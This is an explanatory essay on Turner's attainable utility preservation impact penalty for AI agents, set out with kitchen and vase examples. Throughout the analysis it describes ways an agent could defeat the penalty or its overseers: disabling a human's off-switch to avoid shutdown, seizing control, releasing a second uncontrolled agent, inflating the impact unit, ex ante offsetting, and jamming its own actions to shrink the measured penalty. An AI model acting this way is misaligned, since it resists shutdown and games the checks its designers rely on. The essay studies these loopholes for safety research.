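# Partial-plan comparisons in impact penalties: isolating the long-term effect of each action

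## What an impact penalty compares

An impact penalty is a deduction from an AI agent's score that grows with how much the agent's behaviour changes the world or what the agent could still achieve in it. AI safety researchers study such penalties as a guard against side effects, which are harmful changes that an agent causes while pursuing its goal because nobody told it not to. Every impact penalty compares what happens under the agent's behaviour with some other course of events that the designer imagines. Alex Turner proposed partial-plan comparison in 2018 as one way to make this comparison. The agent's software works out two versions of its plan, one that stops just before a given action and another that stops just after it. In both versions the agent does nothing for the remaining time, and the difference at the end counts as the effect of that action.

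### Why penalise impact in general

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The discussion below uses this example throughout, but sets it in a kitchen with a clock on the wall and a washing machine in the corner.

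The designer can subtract points for a broken vase, but the robot could also short an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify and penalise every possible disruption. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) cites this case and argues that designers cannot feasibly foresee all such effects and encode them in advance.

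*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward into two parts. The task part covers the box, and the designer can write it fairly easily because they built the robot for that purpose. The environment part covers how the robot should treat everything else. It is harder to write because the designer has to anticipate whatever can go wrong outside the task. A general penalty on change is a rough substitute for the environment part. It has some chance of working because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random disturbance is more likely to make a kitchen worse than better.

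That holds only on average. A robot that shuts the window before a storm has changed the kitchen for the better, but a plain impact penalty still penalizes the change. Lindner and colleagues think that the measure of impact will eventually need some way to tell whether a change is good or bad. This seems right, though the designer would then have to do some of the work of specifying values that they had hoped to avoid.

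*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) also argues for impact penalties, but for very powerful systems. Even a goal like curing one person's cancer is dangerous for such a system, because killing the patient also destroys the cancer cells. The usual remedy is to add safety clauses to the goal, such as not killing or imprisoning anyone, but more clauses are needed as the system grows more capable. Armstrong and Levinstein instead propose requiring low impact, so that the system kills a few cancer cells and otherwise disrupts nothing.

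A different argument starts from designers making mistakes and later correcting them. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) point out in *Conservative Agency* that a correction comes too late if the agent has already broken the expensive equipment that the corrected goal requires. An agent that remains able to achieve many different goals will often remain able to achieve the right one, even though nobody has yet specified it.

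*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of an omelette to explain why irreversible changes should be penalized rather than prohibited. Breaking eggs is irreversible, like breaking a vase, but making an omelette requires it. A rule against irreversible changes would therefore forbid the omelette however much the owner wanted it. A penalty of the right size outweighs the few seconds the robot saves by walking through the vase, but not the reward for making breakfast.

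### The terms

The agent is the robot together with its software. Time is divided into steps of, say, one minute. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation, such as a camera image. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent is considering, such as walking to the box, lifting it, carrying it across and setting it down. The state is the condition of the whole kitchen at one step, including the vase and the hands of the clock.

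One available action is the no-op, written ∅, in which the agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues assume that it has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is five steps away counts for about 0.59.

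Attainable utility is how well an agent could do at a given goal from now on if it pursued that goal optimally. For example, the goal might be to put flowers in the vase, with a reward of 1 once they are in. If the robot could do this in five steps, its attainable utility for the flower goal is 0.59. Once the vase is broken, that utility falls to 0. The flower goal is an auxiliary goal, which the robot never has to pursue and which the designer supplies only to measure impact.

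### The measure of difference

Most proposals fit one formula, which Lindner and colleagues give in nearly this form:

score at step t = R(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ ; bₜ)

R is the reward the designer wrote, sₜ is the actual state, and bₜ is the baseline, the state it is compared with. The function d measures how far apart the two states are, and the weight λ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The robot breaks the vase anyway if λ is too low and never moves if λ is too high. Armstrong and Levinstein also put an upper bound on the task reward but none on the penalty, so that a huge success cannot outweigh the penalty for a huge impact.

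Krakovna and colleagues showed that designers can choose the baseline and the measure separately, and that each causes different faults. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) keep this division and add a third problem, the agent's model of the world. A sensible penalty counts only effects that the agent could foresee. Lifting a finger may alter next year's weather, for example, but no one could have predicted how.

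The measure cannot be mere physical difference, because every action rearranges an enormous number of atoms. In one early proposal, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest tracking millions or billions of coarse facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Later work mostly measures what the agent could still do.

The simplest version asks whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. It has an obvious defect, which is that one broken vase already makes the baseline unreachable, so the penalty is at its maximum and ninety-nine further vases cost nothing. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues introduced, repairs this by looking at all states:

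d(s ; b) = average over all states x of max( reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0 )

Here reach(s, x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x with certainty and without discounting, and it falls towards 0 as reaching x takes longer or becomes less likely. Suppose the kitchen holds two vases, each whole or broken, and the robot can stand in one of two places, which makes eight states. With both vases whole, the robot can reach all eight. After it breaks one, it can reach only four, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. After it breaks both, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 6/8, or 0.75. The simpler measure gives 1 in both cases.

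Attainable utility preservation (AUP), Turner's family of penalties, measures changes in attainable utility for a set of auxiliary goals instead of changes in access to states. The goals need not be well chosen. In Turner and colleagues' small simulated grids, five randomly generated goals were enough to produce careful behaviour. Relative reachability penalizes only lost access, because the "max" in the formula above discards every gain. AUP takes the absolute difference, so it penalizes gains as well.

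Suppose, for example, that the robot breaks the vase, and attainable utility for the flower goal falls from 0.6 to 0. On the same errand it pockets the owner's keys, and attainable utility for a second auxiliary goal, tidying the locked cellar, rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Averaged over the two goals, a penalty on losses alone is 0.3. The AUP penalty, before scaling, is 0.6 because it counts the gain from taking the keys as much as the loss from breaking the vase.

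Turner and colleagues defend penalising an agent for becoming more capable by describing a case in which the agent expects its owner to switch it off. If it hides, it can still pursue all its auxiliary goals, whereas if it does nothing it can pursue none. Hiding therefore raises attainable utility for every auxiliary goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalise it. Naiff and Goel report a gap in this defence. An agent may build a second agent outside its own control, and the power that the second agent gains need not appear in the first one's penalty.

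Krakovna and colleagues note that the two differences between the measures are independent, so a designer could count gains in access to states, or only losses in attainable utility.

### The baseline

Suppose the owner switches the robot on at nine o'clock. The most obvious baseline is the starting state, the kitchen as it was at nine, which stays fixed for the whole run. Ten minutes later, the wall clock shows ten past nine, but the clock in the baseline still shows nine. Any measure that includes the position of the hands counts this as a difference and lowers the robot's score, even if the robot stood still the whole time. Worse, the robot can improve its score by stopping the clock.

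A clock is a mild case because someone can always turn the hands back, so a measure based on reachability would put little weight on them. An eaten meal is more serious because no one can restore it. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry human. The agent can reach its own goal equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Under the starting-state baseline, both relative reachability and the attainable-utility measure led agents to take the dish, according to *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post that summarises the experiments. The simpler reachability measure did not lead agents to take it, but only because its penalty was already at the maximum whatever happened to the sushi.

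The inaction baseline removes this fault by comparing the current situation with the one that would now hold if the agent had never acted. The clock advances and the human eats the sushi in both situations, so neither change counts against the agent. Armstrong and Levinstein use a slightly different version in which nobody ever switches the system on. Lindner and colleagues observe that the two versions can lead to different outcomes, because the mere presence of a robot may change how people behave.

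Under the inaction baseline, however, a single effect can add to the penalty at every later step. If the robot breaks the vase at 9:05, the imagined kitchen still has a whole vase at noon and next week, so the robot keeps losing points for the same accident. This can also give the agent an incentive to offset, which means cancelling an earlier effect of its own, even a good one, to reduce the measured penalty.

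Turner and colleagues therefore introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the situation that would hold if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The imagined kitchen branches off from the real one at every step, so each action is compared only once, and doing nothing is never penalized. The baseline also includes other people's responses. If the owner sweeps up the pieces and buys a plastic jug, the next comparison starts from a kitchen with a plastic jug in it.

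For a robot that broke the vase at five past nine and takes a harmless step just before ten past, the three baselines give these results:

| Baseline | Imagined kitchen at ten past nine | What counts against the robot now |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Clock at nine, vase whole | The clock and the vase |
| Inaction | Clock at ten past, vase whole | The vase, again |
| Stepwise inaction | Clock at ten past, vase already broken | Nothing; the vase counted once, at five past |

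*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) stresses that a baseline describes what happens by default and is used to filter out changes the agent did not cause. None of these baselines describes how the kitchen ought to be, and the default may itself be bad. For example, it is unsafe for a robot to suddenly do nothing while holding a heavy box.

The stepwise baseline, however, can miss delayed effects. Suppose that instead of knocking the vase over, the robot lifts it out of its path at 9:05 and sets it on top of the running washing machine. The vibration slowly moves the vase to the edge, and it falls at 9:15. Just after the robot puts the vase on the machine, the vase is intact both in the actual kitchen and in the one where the robot did nothing. Attainable utility for the flower goal has hardly changed, because an agent that wanted the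 vase could still take it down in time. From the next minute on, the baseline starts from a kitchen where the vase is already on the machine. The vase would then break even if the robot did nothing more, so no action is penalized for it.

The breakage happens some time after the action, so the comparison has to include later events. The designer must imagine what happens over time in two kitchens, one with the vase on the machine and one without, and decide how long to follow them and what the robot does in the meantime. The designer needs to make these choices so that the comparison shows the long-term effect of one action.

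## How the penalty for a single action is computed

*Towards a New Impact Measure* (Turner, 2018), the post that introduced AUP, makes both choices the same way for every action. The agent's software follows the two kitchens to the end of the robot's plan, and the robot does nothing in either kitchen during that time.

### The argument for partial plans

Turner wanted to "isolate the impact of each action", and the comparison works like a controlled experiment. Both branches share everything that happened before the action, and the robot does nothing afterwards in either. Only one action differs, so any difference that the agent's model predicts at the end must come from that action. If the vase is in pieces at half past nine in the branch where the robot put it on the machine, and whole in the other, then putting it there broke it, even though it stood undamaged for ten minutes.

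Other comparisons lose part of this information. Comparing the whole plan with doing nothing shows that the plan broke the vase, but not which step did it. Comparing the two kitchens one minute after the action identifies the step but misses the fall.

The rest of the kitchen may well behave differently in the two branches. The agent's model also covers people, so if the owner would notice the vase and take it down, the model accounts for that and the penalty is smaller.

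Turner had used the same construction in an earlier post about clinginess. A clingy agent restrains other people as well as itself, because it is penalized for their changes too. To identify which effects the agent was responsible for, Turner compared shortened versions of its policy π, the rule that determines what it does in each situation. The shortened policy π:t follows π for the first t steps and then does nothing. The effects of step t are those that occur under π:t but not under π:t−1.

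A reader objected that this would miss the damage if the agent put a vase on a conveyor belt and it broke a few steps later. Turner replied that he had meant both simulations to continue indefinitely but had not said so. Under that reading, the breakage appears in only one simulation and counts exactly once.

In the clinginess post, Turner also counted an effect of a partial plan only if it occurred under the full plan. For example, if an agent pushes a vase off a table and then catches it, the vase would break only if the plan stopped between the push and the catch, so the break isn't counted. AUP replaces lists of effects with attainable utilities and has no such filter, so it penalizes the push as though the vase would break, and then penalizes the catch as well.

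### The formulas

At step t the agent has a history h and considers a plan of actions aₜ, aₜ₊₁ and so on up to aₜ₊ₙ. A goal u gives a score between 0 and 1 to any sequence of actions and observations. The agent's model p gives the probability of each observation o, given everything that came before it. With the notation slightly simplified, attainable utility for u after action aₜ is:

Qᵤ(h aₜ) = Σ over oₜ, max over aₜ₊₁, Σ over oₜ₊₁, …, max over aₜ₊ₘ, Σ over oₜ₊ₘ of [ u(aₜoₜ … aₜ₊ₘoₜ₊ₘ) × p(oₜ | h aₜ) × … × p(oₜ₊ₘ | h aₜoₜ … aₜ₊ₘ) ]

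The bracket contains the score u gives to one possible future, multiplied by the probability of that future. Each Σ sums over the possible observations and each max picks the best action, because the agent can choose its actions but not its observations. The result is the expected score of an agent that does as well as possible at u until step t + m, where m is called the horizon. This version has no discount factor and leaves out whatever happens after the horizon.

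The goal u scores only the steps from t onwards, although the model p predicts from the full history. Turner compares attainable utility to the additional dollars a person could earn within a year, not the dollars they already have. A switched-off agent scores 0 on every goal.

The penalty for one action of the plan, aₜ₊ₖ, is:

Penalty(aₜ₊ₖ) = Σ over u of 2^(−ℓ(u)) × | E[Qᵤ(h-inaction)] − E[Qᵤ(h-action)] |

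The symbols have these meanings:

- k is the position of the action in the plan, starting from 0 for the next action.
- h-inaction is the history so far, followed by the plan up to but not including aₜ₊ₖ, followed by no-ops until step t + n.
- h-action is the same with aₜ₊ₖ included, and with no-ops only after it.
- E is the average over the observations that the model predicts along the way.
- ℓ(u) is the length in bits of a program that computes u, so a goal that needs one more bit gets half the weight.

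The vertical bars take the absolute value, so AUP penalizes gains as well as losses. In the full version, the sum includes every goal that a computer program could express. No real machine can compute this sum, and Turner's worked examples use three or four goals with equal weights.

For the agent's next action, this comparison is the same as the stepwise inaction baseline, as a commenter under *Towards a New Impact Measure* noted, except that Turner lets both branches continue before measuring anything. For later actions in the plan, the branches start from a point that the agent has only predicted.

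### Opening a door, walking and sitting down

Turner illustrates the formula with a plan of three actions, in which the agent opens a door, walks across the room and sits down. To find the penalty for each action, the software compares two histories of three steps each:

| Action | Plan stopped just before it | Plan stopped just after it |
|---|---|---|
| Open | ∅, ∅, ∅ | open, ∅, ∅ |
| Walk | open, ∅, ∅ | open, walk, ∅ |
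| Sit | open, walk, ∅ | open, walk, sit |

The history on the right of each row appears again on the left of the next row, so three actions require only four histories. At the end of each history, the software calculates how well the agent could then pursue each auxiliary goal.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the only auxiliary goal is to greet a visitor who is due shortly. If the agent does nothing for three steps, its attainable utility for this goal is 0.50. If it opens the door and waits, the figure is 0.70, because the visitor can walk straight in. If it also walks to the far side of the room and waits there, the figure drops to 0.40. If it then sits in a chair facing the door, the figure returns to 0.50.

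| Actions carried out before waiting | Attainable utility at the end | Penalty for the latest action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | – |
| Open | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Open, walk | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Open, walk, sit | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The penalties add up to 0.60, even though the agent ends up as able to greet the visitor as if it had never moved. The penalty for walking is 0.30 rather than 0.10 because the comparison is with a room where the door is already open. Penalizing each action separately also prevents the agent from cancelling an earlier penalty by offsetting.

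The total penalty depends on how finely the designer divides the plan into actions. If opening the door and walking were a single action, its penalty would be the difference between 0.50 and 0.40, or 0.10, whereas the penalties for the two separate actions add up to 0.50. Turner noted that dividing a plan more finely can raise the total but never lower it. In a later comment under *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he said he had tentatively found a new version of the long-term penalty that gives the same result no matter how the actions are divided.

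### Measuring at the end and measuring at once

Turner measures attainable utility at the end of the plan "so as to capture impact over time". The penalty therefore includes the effect of the vase falling off the washing machine. At 9:06, attainable utility for the flower goal is still the same in both kitchens, but by 9:30 the vase has fallen in one of them.

However, a measurement at the end misses effects that fade before then. Turner's example is a temporary self-improvement. Suppose the robot borrows the processor of the owner's laptop for ten minutes and then loses access. During those ten minutes it is better at almost everything, but by half past nine the two kitchens are the same again.

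The software therefore also computes an immediate penalty, which compares attainable utility straight after the action with attainable utility straight after a no-op:

Immediate penalty(aₜ) = Σ over u of 2^(−ℓ(u)) × | Qᵤ(h ∅) − Qᵤ(h aₜ) |

The action then costs whichever of the two penalties is larger. With invented figures for the flower goal alone, three actions might compare as follows:

| Action | Immediate penalty | Long-term penalty | Penalty charged |
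|---|---|---|---|
| Put the vase on the running machine | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Borrow the laptop's processor for ten minutes | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Break the vase | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Adding the two penalties would count the broken vase twice, since it is broken both immediately after the action and at half past nine. Using only the larger penalty avoids this, but an agent might then hide some impact in the smaller one. Turner therefore halves the total impact the agent is allowed, which is enough because their sum is never more than twice the larger penalty.

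The full proposal uses a much longer waiting time than these examples. Turner divides time into epochs of, say, 100 years, and the agent plans to the end of the current epoch. The horizon m must be at least one epoch long, so that the immediate penalty covers any advantage the agent could use before the epoch ends.

An action late in the epoch gets less waiting time than an early one. In the door example, the software measures the effect of sitting down with no wait at all. If the robot puts the vase on the machine in the last minute of the epoch, the software takes both measurements while the vase is still whole, so the action gets no penalty. Turner lists this among the proposal's flaws and asks how much agents would delay impactful actions until late in the epoch. He did not have a solution. Letting the epoch grow without limit would probably reduce the long-term effect of even the reference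 action, described below, to zero.

### The unit of impact and the budget

A penalty of 0.1 means little by itself. It depends on which auxiliary goals the designer chose, how they are weighted and how far ahead the horizon lies. Turner therefore measures every penalty against that of a small reference action. The designer builds a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip when the agent sends it a signal. The penalty for sending the signal is the ImpactUnit, and the designer allows the agent a budget of N such units. The agent then ranks its plans by this score:

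score of a plan = u_A(outcome) − Σ over k of Penalty(aₜ₊ₖ) / (N × ImpactUnit)

Here u_A is the agent's own goal, which also takes values between 0 and 1. An action with a scaled penalty above 1 is never worth taking, because even full success at the task would leave the agent with a score below 0, whereas doing nothing has no penalty and scores at least 0.

In one of Turner's examples, an agent can knock over a bucket of red paint, enter a closet through a one-way door, or do nothing. Its own goal is to have the square next to it painted. The four auxiliary goals are to have the square painted, to have it unpainted, to be in the closet, and to be outside it. These four goals have equal weights, N is 1, and the ImpactUnit is 0.5.

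| Action | Goals no longer attainable | Penalty | Scaled penalty | Task score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knock over the paint | Unpainted square | 1/4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Enter the closet | Painted square, being outside | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The agent knocks over the paint and then does nothing.

An agent with a fixed budget has an incentive to tamper with the unit, because if making a paperclip had more impact, everything else would look smaller by comparison. *Towards a New Impact Measure* includes several safeguards. The agent recalculates the ImpactUnit at every step, and any action it expects to increase the unit receives a penalty of 1.01, just enough to rule it out. The designer can also take the smallest non-zero penalty among 50 similar reference actions, and then use the smallest such value the agent has ever calculated as the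 unit. The unit is therefore at most the impact of making a paperclip, and the designer can start N low and raise it gradually until the agent becomes useful.

The software normally calculates the unit from the immediate penalty, because Turner wants the unit to reflect only the resources the paperclip uses up. The long-term penalty for the reference action serves as a warning signal. Suppose the agent is certain that someone will switch it off before the end of the epoch, whatever it does. Attainable utility at the end is then 0 in every branch, so the long-term penalty is 0 for every action, including the reference action and the most destructive ones. When the reference action's long-term penalty is 0, the rule assigns a penalty of 1.01 to every action except the no-op, so the agent does nothing and people can take it offline.

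The agent also has to keep track of the penalties it has already incurred. Suppose it expects a penalty of 0.1 for each press of a button and a task score of 0.5 if the button works. No plan with more than five presses is worthwhile. But if the button keeps failing, an agent that ignores past penalties when it replans at each step may go on pressing it indefinitely. Turner therefore subtracts the penalties already incurred in the epoch from the score of every plan that contains an action. Plans made up entirely of no-ops are exempt, so the agent prefers to do nothing once the total penalty for acting exceeds the task score it could gain.

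These safeguards all make the agent more cautious, possibly to the point of uselessness. One commenter noted that a random action is about as likely to raise the expected ImpactUnit slightly as to lower it, so the rule against raising it could forbid half of the agent's possible actions. Turner called this a great point. The same commenter thought that taking the smallest of 50 units made paralysis even more likely. Turner agreed that designers would probably want to avoid this and said that he had focused on making sure the rules blocked everything bad. He expected that they could be relaxed later without losing safety, but he had not yet shown how.

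### Why the branch starts from the actual history

The history h in the formulas is what has actually happened, including surprises. Turner shows why this matters with an agent that can stand in any of three squares in a row. Its goal is to be in the leftmost square, where it already is. There are three equally weighted auxiliary goals, one for being in each square. N is 1 and the ImpactUnit is 0.5, as before. A human can switch the agent off but must first spend a turn getting out the off-switch, which gives the agent time to disable it.

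The agent initially assigns a 0.1% probability to the human switching it off. Disabling the switch would raise attainable utility for each auxiliary goal from 0.999 to 1, which gives a penalty of 0.001, or 0.002 after scaling. The benefit to the agent's own goal is only 0.001, so it leaves the switch alone.

Then the agent unexpectedly sees the human take out the switch, and it now considers a shutdown almost certain. Turner uses the figures from a related case in which the probability is 95%. Attainable utility for each of the three goals is now 0.05 if the agent does nothing and 1 if it disables the switch. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 0.95, or 1.9 after scaling, which is more than any success at the task could be worth, so the agent does nothing and lets the human switch it off.

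If the software had instead kept the original forecast as its baseline, attainable utility in the baseline would still be 0.999 for each goal. Disabling the switch would bring the agent within 0.001 of that figure, whereas doing nothing and allowing the shutdown would leave it 0.949 short. The scaled penalties would be about 0.002 and 1.9, respectively. The penalty would then give the agent an incentive to resist the human, simply because its first forecast had been wrong.

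The same reasoning answers a question from a commenter under *Towards a New Impact Measure*. An agent could seize control, but if it does nothing, people will soon put it in a box where it can achieve very little. The commenter thought that AUP would penalise going into the box more heavily, because seizing control preserves the agent's abilities. Turner replied that AUP penalises seizing control more heavily, because the agent ends up in the box by default.

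A baseline that includes every unexpected change also includes the damage from accidents. Daniel Filan, who gave Turner detailed feedback, objected that AUP preserves errors where a good safety measure would reduce them. If the robot damages the kitchen by mistake, or an earthquake does, the damaged kitchen becomes the new baseline, and the penalty discourages the robot from changing it much, even to repair it. Turner answered that an agent whose model has just turned out to be wrong should do nothing and let people clean up. Filan agreed for cases where people notice the problem and move to shut the agent down, but he pointed out that they may take a while to notice, and that an earthquake isn't evidence that the agent's model is broken. Filan's objection seems right for natural disasters, but Turner has the better argument about the agent's own mistakes, since a repair based on the same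 faulty model could make things worse.

### What averaging can hide

The long-term penalty averages attainable utility over the possible outcomes in each branch, then takes the difference between the averages. As a result, a gamble can go unpenalized. Suppose the owner sells vases and has one in stock, and the robot can make a bet that leaves either two vases or none, with equal probability. One auxiliary goal scores 0.5 for each vase sold, up to 1. Without the bet, attainable utility is 0.5. With the bet, it is either 1 or 0, which also averages 0.5. The penalty is therefore 0, even though the bet is certain to change the stock.

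Using another goal may produce a penalty for the bet. The flower goal needs only one vase, so its attainable utility is 1 without the bet and 0.5 with it, and the penalty is 0.5. A designer could also take the absolute difference for each possible outcome first and then average. This would penalize the bet even with the first goal alone, since the stock is worth 0.5 more or 0.5 less than before. However, when both branches are uncertain, the designer needs a rule for pairing the outcomes of one with those of the other.

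Turner offered a theorem that bears on whether the designer can count on every gamble to change attainable utility for some other goal. Under the theorem, if the set includes every computable goal, any action that changes attainable utility for the agent's own goal also changes it for at least one other goal. A commenter under *Towards a New Impact Measure* found the proof unclear and suggested the simpler route of constructing a goal by hand. This goal scores 1 for every history in which the agent takes the action and 0 for every history in which it does nothing instead. Any action other than the no-op changes attainable utility for the goal constructed this way.

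However, it offers little protection against gambles. It responds as strongly to a harmless action as to a reckless one, and its weight is small if the program has to specify a long history. It also has no effect on the long-term penalty for any action except the last in the plan. For earlier actions, scoring begins at the end of the wait, when both branches continue with the same no-op, so the scoring never covers the action the goal is supposed to detect.

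With a restricted set of goals, even the theorem no longer holds. Another commenter described a set in which every goal gives some weight to intact vases and some to intact flowerpots, and scores 0 if both are broken beyond repair. The set can contain infinitely many goals, but if both are already broken when the agent starts, it scores 0 on every goal whatever it does. Turner accepted this but suspected that many finite sets would still work in practice, because an agent that gains or loses power usually becomes better or worse at most goals at once. Such a set would produce a penalty for a bet that changes the agent's power on average, but not for one that is equally likely to double or destroy its power, if the goals happen to be as evenly balanced as the first vase seller's.

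### Goals that cannot see the past

Filan's other objection is that u scores only the steps after the measurement begins, so it ignores what the agent did before. His example is a goal of dancing on the first step of one's life and then doing nothing. Whether the agent has achieved this is settled once the first step is over. But the formula applies u to a new sequence that starts later, so the next step counts as the first one, and the score depends on whether the agent can dance then.

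Turner saw nothing wrong with this result. Attainable utility is meant to measure what an agent could achieve if it started on the goal now, and an agent that can still dance has kept that ability. Another commenter asked about a goal of doing something exactly once. Turner asked whether an agent that had done many jumping jacks and then crippled itself should still count as good at jumping jacks. The commenter answered that if the goal was to do exactly five in the history of the universe, an agent that had done five would have permanently met the goal, but under the formula it would have to do five more. Turner suggested thinking of each auxiliary goal as belonging to an alien agent that has just arrived and can take no credit for what someone else did. The commenter was mostly convinced but still found the idea somewhat weird.

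Filan then gave a harder example, in which an agent is playing Go online against his friend Rohin and has the auxiliary goal of beating him. The agent uses one action to irreversibly replace Rohin with GNU Go, a simple Go program, while the screen continues to show Rohin's name. The agent can no longer beat Rohin, but u depends only on the moves and the name on the screen from then on, and these look like an ordinary game against Rohin. As far as Filan could tell, the penalty would not reflect any loss.

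Turner replied that the goal in this example does not depend on who the opponent is, whether or not the agent makes the switch, and that a goal that did depend on this would show the difference. Filan answered that the goal could depend on the name on the screen, which the switch makes unreliable. Turner then attributed the problem to a separate issue, that the calculation of Q excludes one time step, and said he expected to correct it soon.

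That correction would help only if the missing step is the one in which the agent makes the switch. A more general remedy is to compute u over the entire history, as a commenter proposed on the LessWrong copy of the post, which Turner published under the name TurnTrout. The goal can then give a score of 0 to every win that follows the switch. But this change also brings back the jumping-jacks problem. An agent that has already met its goal would keep a perfect score however badly it crippled itself afterwards, so the penalty would not reflect the damage.

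Turner's reply therefore works if the auxiliary goals are meant to measure the agent's general capability, since whether the opponent is really Rohin makes no difference to that measurement. The reply works less well for his broader description of AUP as preserving the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, because many ordinary goals depend on facts that the agent's later observations do not reveal. Filan concluded that Turner would have to give up that description.

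Another commenter on *Towards a New Impact Measure* imagined an agent whose default is to switch off its observations for an hour. Instead of doing this, it releases a second agent that kills everyone and replaces them with robots that behave as the people would have. The first agent could then be just as able as before to achieve goals that depend only on its own actions and observations, and the penalty could be close to zero.

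## What charging each action separately guarantees

In the door example, the penalties add up to 0.60 although the net change is zero, because AUP adds up the size of every change in attainable utility, whether an increase or a decrease. Most of the proposal's formal properties follow from this.

### Why a later action cannot lower the total

V₀ is the attainable utility of one auxiliary goal if the agent does nothing until the end of the plan. V₁ is the attainable utility if the agent takes the first action and then does nothing, V₂ is the attainable utility if it takes the first two actions and then does nothing, and so on. In the door example, V₀ through V₃ are 0.50, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.50.

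total penalty = |V₁ − V₀| + |V₂ − V₁| + |V₃ − V₂| = 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.60

net change = V₃ − V₀ = 0

Turner proves that no later action can reduce the total penalty. Each term is an absolute value, so it is never negative, and adding it can't make the sum smaller. This still holds when the terms are weighted and added up over many goals.

The proof requires the earlier terms to stay unchanged. If a fourth action made the plan longer, the wait after the first three actions would also get longer, and their penalties might change. This doesn't happen in the full proposal, because every plan runs to the last step of the same epoch. A new action replaces a no-op without changing the plan's length.

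Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Under the inaction baseline, the agent can take the vase off, collect the reward and then put the vase back, so that the world again matches the one in which it never acted. Suppose that rescuing the vase changes average attainable utility by 0.3. Under Turner's rule, putting it back costs another 0.3, and the agent that does both has a total of 0.6. (Some offsetting is desirable, and the rule discourages that too.)

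This result does not require the absolute value. A penalty on losses alone is also never negative, and in the door example it would be 0.30, all of it for walking. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which restates AUP, keeps the absolute value because it helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities.

The proof also leaves a loophole. Before touching the vase, the agent could build a machine that, at the press of one button, lifts the vase off the belt and then returns it. Pressing the button then has almost no lasting effect, and no later action is needed. Turner calls this ex ante offsetting, because the agent arranges the cancellation in advance. To block it, he suggests a further rule that gives a penalty of 1.01 to any action that does not improve the agent's prospects for its own goal compared with doing nothing. Fitting the part that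 returns the vase brings the agent no closer to its reward, so the rule forbids that step. But if "build the machine" counts as a single action, the rule permits all of it because part of it is useful. Turner expected some version of the rule to work but did not prove it.

### Carrying past penalties forward

The sum of penalties never falls, but this helps only if the agent still counts past penalties when it replans. Turner therefore subtracts them from the score of every plan except doing nothing.

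Subtracting past penalties changes the agent's choice only because the plan to do nothing is exempt. If the software subtracted the same amount from every plan, the ranking would stay the same. After five failed presses of the button, the past penalties total 0.5. A sixth press would add a penalty of 0.1 and could still earn 0.5 from the task, so it scores at most 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.1. Doing nothing scores 0, so the agent stops.

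### Judging a plan the same way later

An agent is dynamically consistent if it expects to judge a plan the same way later as it does now. People are often inconsistent, as when they want in the morning to go to bed early but in the evening want to stay up. An artificial agent that foresees such a change in its judgment has a reason to restrict its own later choices, or to interfere with the penalty before it applies.

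Turner's theorem states that if the ImpactUnit stays constant, a plan's expected score is the same whether the agent works it out at the start or partway through. As the agent carries out the plan, each penalty moves from the forecast to the record of past penalties, and the score subtracts it in either place. Suppose the door plan has a task score of 1, and N × ImpactUnit is also 1 so that the penalties need no scaling:

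- At the start, the score is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.
- After the agent opens the door, it is 1 − 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.40.

Without the carried-forward 0.20, the score would have jumped to 0.60 as soon as the door was open.

The assumption of a constant ImpactUnit matters because if the unit halved just after the agent opened the door, the remaining penalties would double to 0.80 and the score would drop to 0. In the full proposal, the unit can fall but not rise. Turner argues informally that the agent still stays consistent, because it scales each future penalty by the unit it predicts for that step and has no reason to expect its model to change in a particular direction. That seems right as long as the agent's forecast includes the falls. A consistent agent may change its plans after an unforeseen fall, because the fall is new information.

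The exemption for doing nothing causes more trouble, and the proof does not deal with it. Before the first press of the button, the agent prefers to press a sixth time if the first five presses fail, because a successful sixth press would leave it with 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, while stopping would leave it with 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Once five presses have failed, the exemption raises the score for stopping from −0.5 to 0, so the agent prefers to stop. The theorem therefore covers a plan only while the rest of it still contains an action. The change of preference here makes the agent more cautious, which is the purpose of the rule. A fixed ceiling on the total could stop the agent after five presses without any change of preference.

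Critics of AUP have also found that an agent can reduce its penalty by closing off some of its own actions, because attainable utility is the best the agent could do with the actions open to it. Suppose the robot's errand takes it past the cellar door, and the only auxiliary goal is to reach the cellar quickly. Attainable utility rises from 0.5 to 0.9 as the robot approaches the door and falls back to 0.5 as it walks on, so the total penalty is 0.8. If the robot first jams its own steering so that it cannot turn towards the cellar for the rest of the day, attainable utility might drop to 0.3 and stay there for the whole walk, for a total penalty of only 0.2.

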